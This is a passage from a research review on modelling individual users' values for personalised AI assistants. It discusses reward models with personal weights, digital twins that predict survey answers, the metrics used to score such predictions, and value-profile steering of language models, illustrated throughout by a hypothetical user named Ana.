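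The past examples seem to have helped more than the profiles. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 56.7% on Chatbot Arena without personal information, 53.7% with a profile alone, and 62.0% with examples alone. The three conditions ranked in the same order on PRISM. A profile might include that Ana values her family but leave out what a particular choice shows, such as her refusal to use her father's illness as an excuse.

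PRISM participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used another language model to check the profiles against these statements. It rated profiles from the largest model as matching their own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement 46% to 47% of the time. The profiles therefore contained some information about the individual, but most of the apparent fit was not specific to that person.

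Bose and colleagues had reported much better results on PRISM. With about four comparisons from each newcomer, LoRe predicted 71% of choices, compared with 61% for a pooled model. After corresponding with Bose and colleagues, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) attributed the high figures to a bug in the published code in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code formatted the chosen reply as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise the rejected reply by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies alike, accuracy in their own run fell from about 98% to 59%, level with the reward model that LoRe started from.

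They then tested a version of the method that splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$$

Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same reward, so the drop in accuracy measures what the personal part contributes. The test used 200 people from another dataset, Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part predicted their choices about 3 points better than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 newcomers, a personal part fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, and one fitted to fifty did not improve it.

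The method can find planted personal preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues added to the PRISM data an artificial preference that half the users held and half opposed, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they planted it in the numbers a reward model already used to describe each reply. That model had learned from pooled choices, and its numbers stayed frozen. Simulations by Barreto and colleagues suggest that pooled training can discard the qualities on which people differ. If that happened here, the method could not have found those qualities in the real data.

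People's preferences may still differ despite this result. The frozen numbers may omit the differences, or the participants may choose too inconsistently between chatbot answers for them to show. Retraining the features with the raters' labels on this dataset would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does, the evidence from real users gives little reason to expect personal weights learned from thirty comparisons to do much better than a good pooled model, at least for ordinary chatbot answers. Ana's reply to the company might be a better case for personal weights, because people in her position would disagree about it more.

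### Features without names

Unlike named value concepts, unnamed features can represent anything that affects people's choices, including considerations nobody thought to list. With enough data, we would expect them to fit at least as well as named concepts. We don't know how much better they fit, if at all, because none of the comparisons above tests both on the same people.

The disadvantage is that Ana can't check them. Barreto and colleagues describe each feature as a criterion that people use, but a single feature may have no stable meaning. Suppose Ana's weights on features $a$ and $b$ are 0.5 and −0.5. A second program might learn the features $a+b$ and $a-b$ instead, with weights of 0 and 0.5. Both programs give every reply exactly the same reward:

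$$0.5a-0.5b=0\,(a+b)+0.5\,(a-b)$$

Yet Ana appears to like the first feature in one program and to be indifferent to it in the other. Eldagla and colleagues show that any such remixing leaves their model's predictions unchanged. The same is true of the reward-feature model, whose weights are just as unrestricted, so only the total reward has a definite meaning.

Developers could try to name the total afterwards by comparing its direction with directions for known concepts. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write example texts for six concepts, then computed a direction from each model's texts for each concept. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that they point partly in opposite directions. The cosine between the two models' directions was 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence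 and −0.25 for repetition, although both sets of repetition texts looked correct. Changing the model that writes the examples could therefore reverse a report that Ana dislikes repetition.

Naming concepts in advance doesn't guarantee that they are distinct either. In an earlier set of eleven concepts, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a model using both would in effect have counted the same quantity twice.

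A design that mixes named and unnamed features would keep some of the advantages of each. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add handcrafted features to their model. Ana's assistant could use scores for care, achievement and security, and add unnamed features only for what these scores leave unexplained. If deferring scores 2.2 higher than accepting and the named features account for 1.9 of that, Ana can see most of the reason and correct a weight that looks wrong. If they account for only 0.3, the assistant should not tell her that it ranks deferring higher because she cares about her father. The developers would have to fit the named features first, because an unnamed feature that tends to accompany care could otherwise take the weight that belongs to care.

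A written profile is easier to correct than a list of weights, but correcting it might not improve the assistant's choices. Ryan and colleagues' profiles did not make the larger language model's predictions more accurate, whether or not the model was also given past examples. Ana would need to compare some of the assistant's decisions before and after her edit to tell whether it helped.

### When the features leave someone out

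Ana may care about something that no combination of the shared features can express. Suppose the features measure only a letter's warmth and length. Two drafts are equally warm and long, but one falsely says that the job has always been her dream. Ana always rejects that draft because she won't tell even a polite lie. The feature difference is (0, 0), so the update adds nothing to her weights, and after a thousand such choices the model would still give each draft a 50% chance of being chosen.

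The error is worse if the missing concern usually accompanies a feature that the model has. Suppose most of the warm drafts Ana sees contain a polite lie. She rejects them, and the program infers that she dislikes warmth. It will then rank a cold, dishonest letter above a warm, honest one, and more comparisons of the same kind will increase its confidence in that ranking.

People with unusual concerns are most at risk, because training is unlikely to use one of 32 features for something that matters to one rater in a thousand. Barreto and colleagues tested newcomers whose tastes had a different distribution from the raters', and found that the personal model lost much less accuracy than the pooled one. But every simulated person judged by the same 13 properties, so no newcomer had a concern that the raters lacked.

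Restricting the weights can prevent a system from representing someone's values even when it has the right feature. With a single feature and no negative weights, everyone must rank replies in the same order. On simulated people with opposed tastes, LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, predicted 51% of choices with one feature, while a version that allows them predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second feature, in effect the reverse of the first, to reach similar accuracy.

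Ana's assistant could look for a missing feature by asking her some questions twice. If she repeats her own answers 90% of the time but the model predicts only 60% of them, her inconsistency can't explain the gap. The model may need more comparisons to fit her weights, but if the gap remains as she answers more, it is probably missing a feature. The developers could then recruit raters who share her concern, or add a feature that detects untrue statements.

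Ana could also tell the assistant never to write anything untrue on her behalf. A language model can apply that rule without a learned feature for it, provided it follows the rule rather than its own judgement of a good letter. When Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a simulated person's choices as examples, both models predicted further choices no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and used their own standards. The researchers may have encouraged this by asking the models to judge quality impartially rather than to predict what this person would choose.

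## How closely do models of individuals match the people they model?

Suppose Ana's assistant correctly predicts 73% of her answers to a survey. Its accuracy may reflect what is particular to Ana, or she may answer as most people do. How good 73% is also depends on how often she would repeat her answers if asked again. Researchers have tested such predictions on thousands of people, mostly with digital twins, which are language models given one person's data and asked to answer questions as that person would. Some studies report that twins predict people's answers almost as accurately as people repeat them, and others that twins do hardly better than a guess about people in general. The results differ partly because researchers score predictions differently.

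### Three ways to score a prediction

Raw accuracy is the most common measure. Some studies count how often the model picks exactly the same option as the person. Others count how close it gets, including Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, who use

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{average miss}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83.

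Relative accuracy is raw accuracy divided by people's test-retest consistency, scored the same way. Correlation across people measures, for each question, whether people with higher predicted answers gave higher answers. It is 1 if predicted and actual answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

If Ana, her brother and Marko rate the statement "adult children should live near an ill parent" at 7, 5 and 6, their average rating is 6.

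| Prediction | Ana | Brother | Marko | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Right order, but two points too low | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Their own answers two weeks later | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Predicting the average for everyone is as accurate as using the three people's own later answers, although it contains no information about how they differ. Strictly, the correlation for a constant prediction is undefined, but we can count it as zero here. The prediction in the second row captures every difference between the three people but has the lowest accuracy.

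Some studies instead calculate a correlation across questions for each person. This correlation can be high just because some statements are more popular than others, even if the model captures nothing specific to that person. For example, if Ana answers three questions with 7, 2 and 5, and the average answers are 6, 3 and 4, the averages correlate with hers at 0.95.

Relative accuracy can exceed 1. If Ana gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

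### What a two-hour interview adds

The best-known optimistic result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they have since revised using a newer language model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, health, money and politics, and ended by asking what they valued most. The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

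The researchers gave a language model one person's interview, survey answers or both, and asked it to predict answers they had withheld. A prediction counted as accurate only if it exactly matched the option the person chose on the General Social Survey.

| What the model received | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 | Relative accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 | Relative accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
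| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave relative accuracies of 86% for both sources, 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 74% for demographics. Later papers often quote 85% for the interviews. This figure is also relative to people's own consistency, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, so it doesn't mean the model got 85% of the answers right.

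These figures look less impressive next to a prediction that ignores the individual. Choosing the most common answer to every question is right 59.3% of the time, a relative accuracy of about 0.75. The demographic details improve on this by only about one percentage point. The interview and survey together improve on it by 13.5 points, about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. This substantial gain is a better indication of how much the model learned about individuals than its relative accuracy of 0.92.

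Replacing GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy both with and without the interview. The interview improved accuracy over demographics by 9.4 points with GPT-4o and by 9.0 points with Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model seems to be better at predicting Americans in general, but no better at using what a particular person said in the interview.

Park and colleagues also ran a version of the person test, comparing each simulation's answers with the real person's and with those of a generic simulation given no information about any individual. The demographic simulations matched the generic one 75% of the time and the person they modeled only 61% of the time. Simulations with the interview and survey matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person they modeled 73% of the time. So on these survey questions, the richer simulations do represent something about the individual.

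Outsiders can't fully check the result because the team has not released the interviews. Three authors have co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they report that the study's design and first analyses came before the company.

### The same people, new questions

Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset whose participants had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and background. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The digital twins answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

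| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 measures how close the model's answers are to the person's, so it is not comparable with Park and colleagues' 72.8%. Random answers score 0.629 on this measure. Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person, rather than 14 demographic facts, raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance.

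The correlations are kinder to the full twins, which did better on this measure than the demographic ones. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (A model that knows nothing about anyone can still correlate slightly with the answers, probably because participants in some studies saw different versions of the material.)

A weak correlation could be the model's fault or could come from people's own inconsistency. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these explanations by dividing person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts:

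$$x_{pi}=\mu_i+a_p+b_{pi}+\varepsilon_{pi}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the question, $a_p$ is the person's tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all questions, $b_{pi}$ is their stable view on this question, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Ana's 7 might consist of an average of 5.2, a general tendency of 0.3, a particular view of 1.2 and noise of 0.3. Her values would mostly show up in the 1.2. Centring a value questionnaire removes something close to the general tendency.

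The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. This let the researchers estimate that 38.8% of the variation around the average answers was noise, 6.4% came from general tendencies, and 54.8% came from stable views on particular questions. The language model recovered only about a tenth of these stable views, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. People's inconsistency therefore explains some of the model's failure, but most of what it missed was stable.

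In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting that each person would give the average answer was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This comparison puts the language model at some disadvantage, because someone can calculate the average only after other people have answered the question. The makers of Ana's assistant, for example, won't have a thousand other people's replies to the letter she received.

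The twins contained some personal information. In the 19 new studies, their predictions accounted for 4.44% of the variation around the averages. Reassigning each person's predictions to someone else in the same study reduced this figure to at most 0.036%. A simple statistical model that used the same personal records, along with other people's answers to each question, accounted for 9.0%. The records therefore contain more information about individuals than the language model used, although the language model did not have other people's answers.

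Fine-tuning made the twins seem more realistic as a group but less like the individuals they modeled, so it didn't fix the problem. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned one model on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the stable views it recovered accounted for 1.71 percentage points of the variation, down from 4.31.

### How both results can be right

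How closely the twins in the Twin-2K-500 dataset seem to match people depends heavily on the measure. They were originally reported to have a relative accuracy of 88%. When Ahn and colleagues scored the released predictions on 49 of the questions, the predictions explained 5.28% of the variation around the average answers, about 9% of what a perfect predictor could explain. Both results can be right because a twin can get a high relative accuracy mainly by predicting what people usually say.

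The choice of measure explains only part of the difference between these results. Park and colleagues' simulations did 13.5 points better than predicting the most common answer, and they matched the person they modeled more closely than they matched a generic person. Their questions were also closer to the information the model already had. When it predicted whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, the survey version had that person's answer about sex between young teenagers. The twins in the 19 new studies had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and prices.

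Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the person was married. Leaving these in would have raised the accuracy of the interview simulations from 69.4% to 72.4%. For 200 participants, they also had a language model check each transcript against the remaining questions. Participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of these questions and implied it for another 31%. For instance, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work.

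The interview simulations were still about 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones on questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor clearly implied. The language model that checked the interviews may have missed some clues, but this gap is the best sign in the study that an interview helps with matters it didn't cover.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested twins built from data collected for other purposes. They took 500 people from a decades-old German household panel, withheld 183 questions, and tried 60 combinations of language model, amount of data and way of presenting it. The best accuracy, measured by how close the predicted answers were to the real ones, was 78.8%. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the average in the 19 new studies.

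This result is encouraging, but both figures are the best of many attempts. The panel also covers subjects such as employment, family and household equipment, where one fact often predicts another. For example, a model can predict much about someone's working week from the fact that they are retired. We should therefore expect a higher correlation on this panel than for opinions about unfamiliar subjects, even if the twins are no better.

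In the same study, twins given the raw record of a person's past answers were more accurate than twins given a written summary, for all three language models at the largest amount of data. Ryan and colleagues' comparison of past examples with written profiles had a similar result. In the twin study, asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation but not the accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

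So far, there is little sign that newer language models match individuals more closely than older ones. On the 19 new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro captured less of the variation between people than the older GPT-4.1 did. In Park and colleagues' study, the interview's advantage also stayed about the same size, which fits with this.

### Moral attitudes and real money

Most of the questions in these studies had little to do with ethics, so an overall score may be a poor measure of how well a twin represents someone's values.

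People mention their moral attitudes unprompted less often than facts about themselves. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and they stated just 1% of the latter outright. A model that gets a moral or social question right has therefore usually inferred the answer. For example, one participant said that nobody should impose their principles or morals on others, which gave the model a basis for predicting their view on school prayer. Models predicted attitudes better from survey answers than from interviews, but predicted background, work and religion better from interviews.

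Ahn and colleagues found that the language model recovered about 24% of people's stable individual views on ten questions about support for particular policies. On 29 questions about other things, it recovered less than 1%, although people's views on these were nearly as stable and varied. The researchers don't establish whether the personal data lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. The model may have done better on the policy questions because opinions on different policies tend to go together, so a person's party and ideology reveal a lot about their views on each policy.

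Whether Ana should leave her ill father for a better job has little to do with party politics, and people who vote alike disagree about it. Even if her assistant could predict her views on taxes, that would be weak evidence that it could predict her reply to the company.

The economic games come closer to testing whether people act on a value at their own expense. In one, the participant divides five dollars with a stranger who has no say. The others test trust, returning a favour, contributing to a common pot, and cooperating when betrayal would pay better. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on the interview and survey missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations based on demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by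 0.21.

Two hours of conversation and a long survey didn't help to predict how generous or trusting someone would be. The simulations also favored the choice that earns the most money too strongly. This may be partly because the interviews contained little relevant evidence, since the model that checked the transcripts found a basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how people act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. We would expect the same from Byrnes's account of why people say that family comes first.

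The stakes were a few dollars, and a person who keeps the money may still be very generous to friends. But participants were fairly consistent in these games, so we can't attribute the failure to random choices, though we partly could with the kidney choices.

### Does a good prediction mean that the model represents someone's values?

A list of people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of their stable views, nearly six times as much as the language model did. The list contains no concept of care or honesty. It would score best on any test made up of old questions but would be useless for new ones. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a system represents values.

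The language model in Park and colleagues' study could get an answer right in several ways. It could find the answer in the transcript, work it out from a fact, or guess it from a group the person belongs to, as when someone called themselves very liberal and the model inferred their view of the death penalty. Only some correct answers require anything like a value concept. One participant, for example, objected to imposing morals on others. A model that applied that principle to school prayer and then to an unrelated dispute would be using it much as the person does.

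Predictions on unfamiliar questions are better evidence, because the twins can't simply look up an old answer. The twins have also done worst on these questions. Their accurate predictions of individuals can be explained more simply than by their representing the person's values, and they mostly predict poorly where those simpler explanations don't apply. The 5-point advantage on questions the interviews didn't cover is a modest exception.

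Researchers could look for value concepts more directly by changing the information the model is given. They could remove the passages about Ana's father from her transcript, keep everything about her politics and background, and see which predictions get worse. If only the predictions that depend on care got worse, the model would probably be using what she had said about care. Park and colleagues ran a cruder test, removing a random 80% of each interview. Accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from broad information found throughout an interview. A reason that Ana gave once, and that mattered for one decision, could be removed without visibly changing the score.

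A model that predicts someone's choices poorly may still represent their values. For example, it might contain an accurate record of how much Ana cares about fairness but misjudge what she would do with five dollars, because its predictions treat people in general as more calculating than they are. Correcting that general error would improve its predictions without adding any information about Ana.

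*Identity from the Outside* calls Park and colleagues' result the strongest available evidence that a model can match a particular person, but also describes it as deliberately narrow. The result rests on recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Park and colleagues did not ask participants' friends or relatives whether a simulation behaved like the person they knew, or track the match over years. An assistant could score 73% on these measures and still write a letter that Ana's brother would immediately recognise as one she would never have sent.

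## How do stored values guide action in a particular situation?

Suppose Ana's assistant has an accurate record of her value profile. When the company's letter arrives, the assistant must recognise which value concepts it involves and work out how much each one matters to her. It then has to think of possible replies, compare them, and either send one or ask her first. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the wrong reply, even though the profile is accurate.

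### Picking the values that matter here

Poole and Jahanbakhsh cover the first steps in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. Their system gives advice to someone who has filled in the questionnaire for Schwartz's nineteen values. It starts from the person's centred scores $u_v$, which are negative for values they rate below their own average. For each request, a language model labels every value with a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers,

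$$s_v=u_v\,r_v$$

and selects the two values with the highest products. If every relevance is 0, as with a factual question, it leaves the reply alone. Most requests are probably of that kind. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model sort 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot users, it found only 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values.

For the job offer, Ana's numbers might look like this:

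| Value | Ana's score | Relevance to the offer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | +1.16 | 1 | +1.16 |
| Dependability | +0.82 | 0.5 | +0.41 |
| Achievement | +0.16 | 1 | +0.16 |
| Stimulation | −0.51 | 0.5 | −0.26 |
| Nature | +0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The system selects caring and dependability. The language model's prompt then lists both, with their definitions, as values Ana holds strongly. It also lists as lower priorities up to two relevant values that she rates below her average, which in this case include only stimulation.

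Achievement doesn't appear in the prompt, although it is the job's main attraction. Both selected values favour her father, so the prompt gives the model little reason to choose deferring over declining. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two values because activation steering became weaker and less coherent with more than two. They used the same number for prompts to keep the methods comparable, but a prompt could easily include three or four.

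The relevance labels are the same for everyone, and only the scores are personal. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation can involve different values for different people. For example, Ana may feel she owes her current employer another year, and a labeller given only the company's letter would miss this.

### When an irrelevant value wins

The multiplication causes trouble when Ana cares little about most of what is at stake. Suppose her professional association invites her to give the main speech at its annual dinner.

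| Value | Ana's score | Relevance to the speech | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +0.16 | 1 | +0.16 |
| Nature, and 15 other irrelevant values | various | 0 | 0 |
| Dominance | −0.84 | 0.5 | −0.42 |
| Face | −0.51 | 1 | −0.51 |

Achievement ranks first. Sixteen values that have nothing to do with the speech tie for second, because they score zero and the remaining values score below zero. The formula has no rule for choosing among the sixteen, and Ana's own scores can't break the tie because they have been multiplied by zero. The prompt could therefore state that Ana strongly values nature while the model advises her about a dinner speech.

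In the paper's main description, the method takes the highest products across all nineteen values without first excluding irrelevant ones. An appendix calls the selected values "scenario-relevant", which suggests that the program may filter them, but the paper doesn't state such a rule. Filtering would remove nature but wouldn't solve the problem. Second place would then go to dominance, which Ana rates well below her average, and the prompt would describe it as something she strongly values. Dominance would rank above face only because it is less relevant, which makes its product less negative.

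A better rule would select only values with a positive product, even if that left one value or none. The fault may not have affected the published results much, because every test story centred on a conflict and the labellers could assign up to five values to each side. Simpler cases would be more common for an assistant that handles everyday mail.

### Prompts, steering and adapters

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested three ways of using the selected values on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The first was the prompt alone. The second added activation steering, with one direction for each selected value. The third added adapters, one for each selected value. They trained each adapter on about 137 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair expressing the value and the other not. Because each adapter is trained for a value rather than a person, adding a new user requires only a questionnaire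 and no further training.

The test used 132 stories in which two values conflict. From 959 people who had completed questionnaires, the researchers picked 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. Each method generated 20,064 replies, one to each story for each profile. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each reply reflected each value, from 1 to 6.

The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's scores, calculated over the values relevant to the story. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. Ana's order for the four values involved in the job offer is caring, dependability, achievement and then stimulation. A reply that stresses achievement most, followed by caring, dependability and stimulation, would have a rank correlation of 0.4 with her profile.

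| Method | Rank correlation | Logic, as judged by GPT-4o (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, with steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, with adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost useless. Selecting values worked better than supplying the whole profile, including in smaller tests on a Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the gain seems to come mostly from the list of lower priorities. In a test on half as many replies, the correlation for the selected values without that list fell to 0.295, about the same as for the full profile. For Ana, telling the model that excitement matters little to her may therefore be more useful than repeating that she cares about her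 father.

In one story, which resembles Ana's case, someone has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but three elderly neighbours rely on that person for medicines and a sister has newborn twins. The unpersonalised model advised staying at home. All the versions personalised for someone who prized achievement and self-direction recommended the residency. The version that combined steering with a prompt also did so, but its reasoning was confused, and at one point it warned that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to do something important.

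Unpersonalised replies suit some people better than others. For people who put caring first, these replies had a correlation of 0.20 with their profiles, and adapters raised this to 0.57. For people who put dominance first, adapters raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.41.

The loss of logic may be smaller than the table suggests. When 52 people rated some of the same replies, their average rating fell from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with adapters, while the language model's average fell from 3.97 to 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model rates replies lower for favouring values such as power. The human ratings are consistent with this but noisy, because two people who rated the same reply agreed only slightly better than chance.

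The human ratings of values are less encouraging. In a second study, 51 people rated how strongly a value came across in replies written with and without the selected values in the prompt. Ratings for the targeted values rose by only 0.19 on the six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 (figures are rounded), and ratings for the other values hardly changed. The study did not include replies written with adapters or steering, so the strongest result, 0.522, rests on a language model's ratings, which correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings in the study.

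The measure also doesn't show whether a reply favors the right option, which would matter to Ana. It compares the reply's emphasis with a questionnaire, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they were not trying to predict what people would choose. A letter could stress care throughout and still favor the wrong one of two caring options.

### Scoring each action separately

In that system, the language model compares the options while it writes, so Ana can't tell whether a deferral was among them. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead score each available action separately. Given a situation and an action, their network gives the action a score $\rho$ from −1 to +1 for each of six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. They trained it on about 12,000 household situations and 100,000 actions that GPT-4 had written and scored, after people had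 removed the implausible ones.

The user rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1, and the program stretches these ratings away from the middle. If Ana gives intimacy 0.7 and curiosity 0.4, they become 0.88 and 0.27, so intimacy now counts over three times as much instead of less than twice. Writing $p'$ for the stretched rating, the program scores an action on one value as

$$r=0.3\,\big(1-\big|\,|\rho|-p'\,\big|\big)+0.7\,\rho$$

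It reduces this score somewhat if the value matters less in the situation. Then it compares every pair of actions on each value, weights the results by $p'$, and ranks the actions by how well they do against the others on average.

For intimacy, with $p'=0.88$, the formula rewards a benefit more than it penalizes an equal harm. An action with no effect scores 0.04. One that brings Ana closer to her father by 0.5 scores 0.54, a gain of 0.50, while one that harms their closeness by 0.5 scores −0.16, a loss of only 0.20. This happens because the first part of the formula gives credit to any action whose effect is about as large as Ana's interest in the value, whether the effect is good or bad. Because closeness matters so much to Ana, the program would be too lenient about taking the job abroad.

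Luo and colleagues tested the program on 40 people, who ranked the possible actions in 11 new situations. Its first choice matched the person's 46.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5, the best of the language models they tried. Removing the personal ratings lowered the figure to 31.8%, but that version treated all six values as equally important. The person test requires a comparison with the average person's ratings, and we don't know how well those would have done. The participants also ranked the actions just after rating their values and were told to let those values guide them, so they probably acted more consistently with their ratings than they would in everyday life.

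Errors in scoring can also change which action comes out best. When Luo and colleagues checked how well the network recognised the values in a situation, it was off by 0.19 on average. In the earlier weighted-sum example, changing the care score for declining by 0.03 was enough to change Ana's best reply.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, describes a method for battlefield medicine that also scores each option separately, but compares the scores with a target. A language model rates each choice from 0 to 100 on an attribute such as ingroup bias, meaning how far the choice favours patients from the medic's own side. The prompt includes a few similar cases with their correct ratings. A simple calculation then picks the choice whose rating is closest to the target. If the target is 90 and the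 model rates treating a soldier from the medic's unit at 100 and treating an enemy at 0, the program chooses to treat the soldier.

The target describes a trusted medic, not the patients, and the program should follow that medic's judgement. Adams and colleagues report that the method improved their alignment score by 31% on average over a language model that chose without it. But the score compares the target with the average rating of all the chosen options. With a target of 50, a program that alternated between choices rated 0 and 100 would get a perfect score even though none of its choices matched the target.

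For Ana, a target would also work less well than weights. Suppose hers is 0.4 for achievement and 0.8 for care.

| Reply | Achievement | Care | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and move | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Decline | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Defer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Work from home | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

Working from home is as good for Ana's father as deferring and better for her career, yet it ranks below declining because it exceeds the target for achievement. A target suits attributes that a person wants in moderation, such as the length of a letter, but makes little sense for achievement, which Ana would always like more of.

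*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on replies to moral questions, with targets for care, fairness and four other moral concepts. The method picked the reply closest to the target 58% of the time with a small Llama model and 59% with a 70-billion-parameter one, while random choice would be right about half the time. On ordinary qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, the larger model raised accuracy from 59% to 68%, so the moral scores seem to be the weak point.

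The method still has an advantage over describing the target in a prompt. Language models tend to choose replies that score high on every moral concept, so prompting works poorly for someone who wants a low score on one of them. Choosing the reply by calculation reduces the influence of this tendency, and *Steerable Pluralism* found similar accuracy for high and low targets. The model's scores can also be reused for any number of people, because only the target changes.

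### Do models act on the values they state?

Ana's assistant might list her values correctly and then write a letter that ignores them. Experiments on models' own stated values suggest this could happen. In an example from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), a model answering a question about health in Nigeria disagreed with the value of social power, then chose an action that expressed it.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in written advice. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. For each one, a model first stated which of ten Schwartz values the advice should encourage, discourage or treat as neutral. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning, and another language model judged which values the advice encouraged. These are the results for four models on 500 of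 the situations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.30:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The models did only slightly better than chance, and reasoning before answering made three of the four less consistent. Some of the inconsistency may only reflect short replies. If a model selects six values to encourage but its brief note to Ana has room for only two, the scoring treats the other four as neutral and counts them as disagreements.

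The omissions follow a pattern, though. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it kept security and concern for others more often. An assistant with this habit could note that the job matters to Ana and then give advice that considers only her father. The pattern fits Poole and Jahanbakhsh's difficulty in steering a model towards power and wealth.

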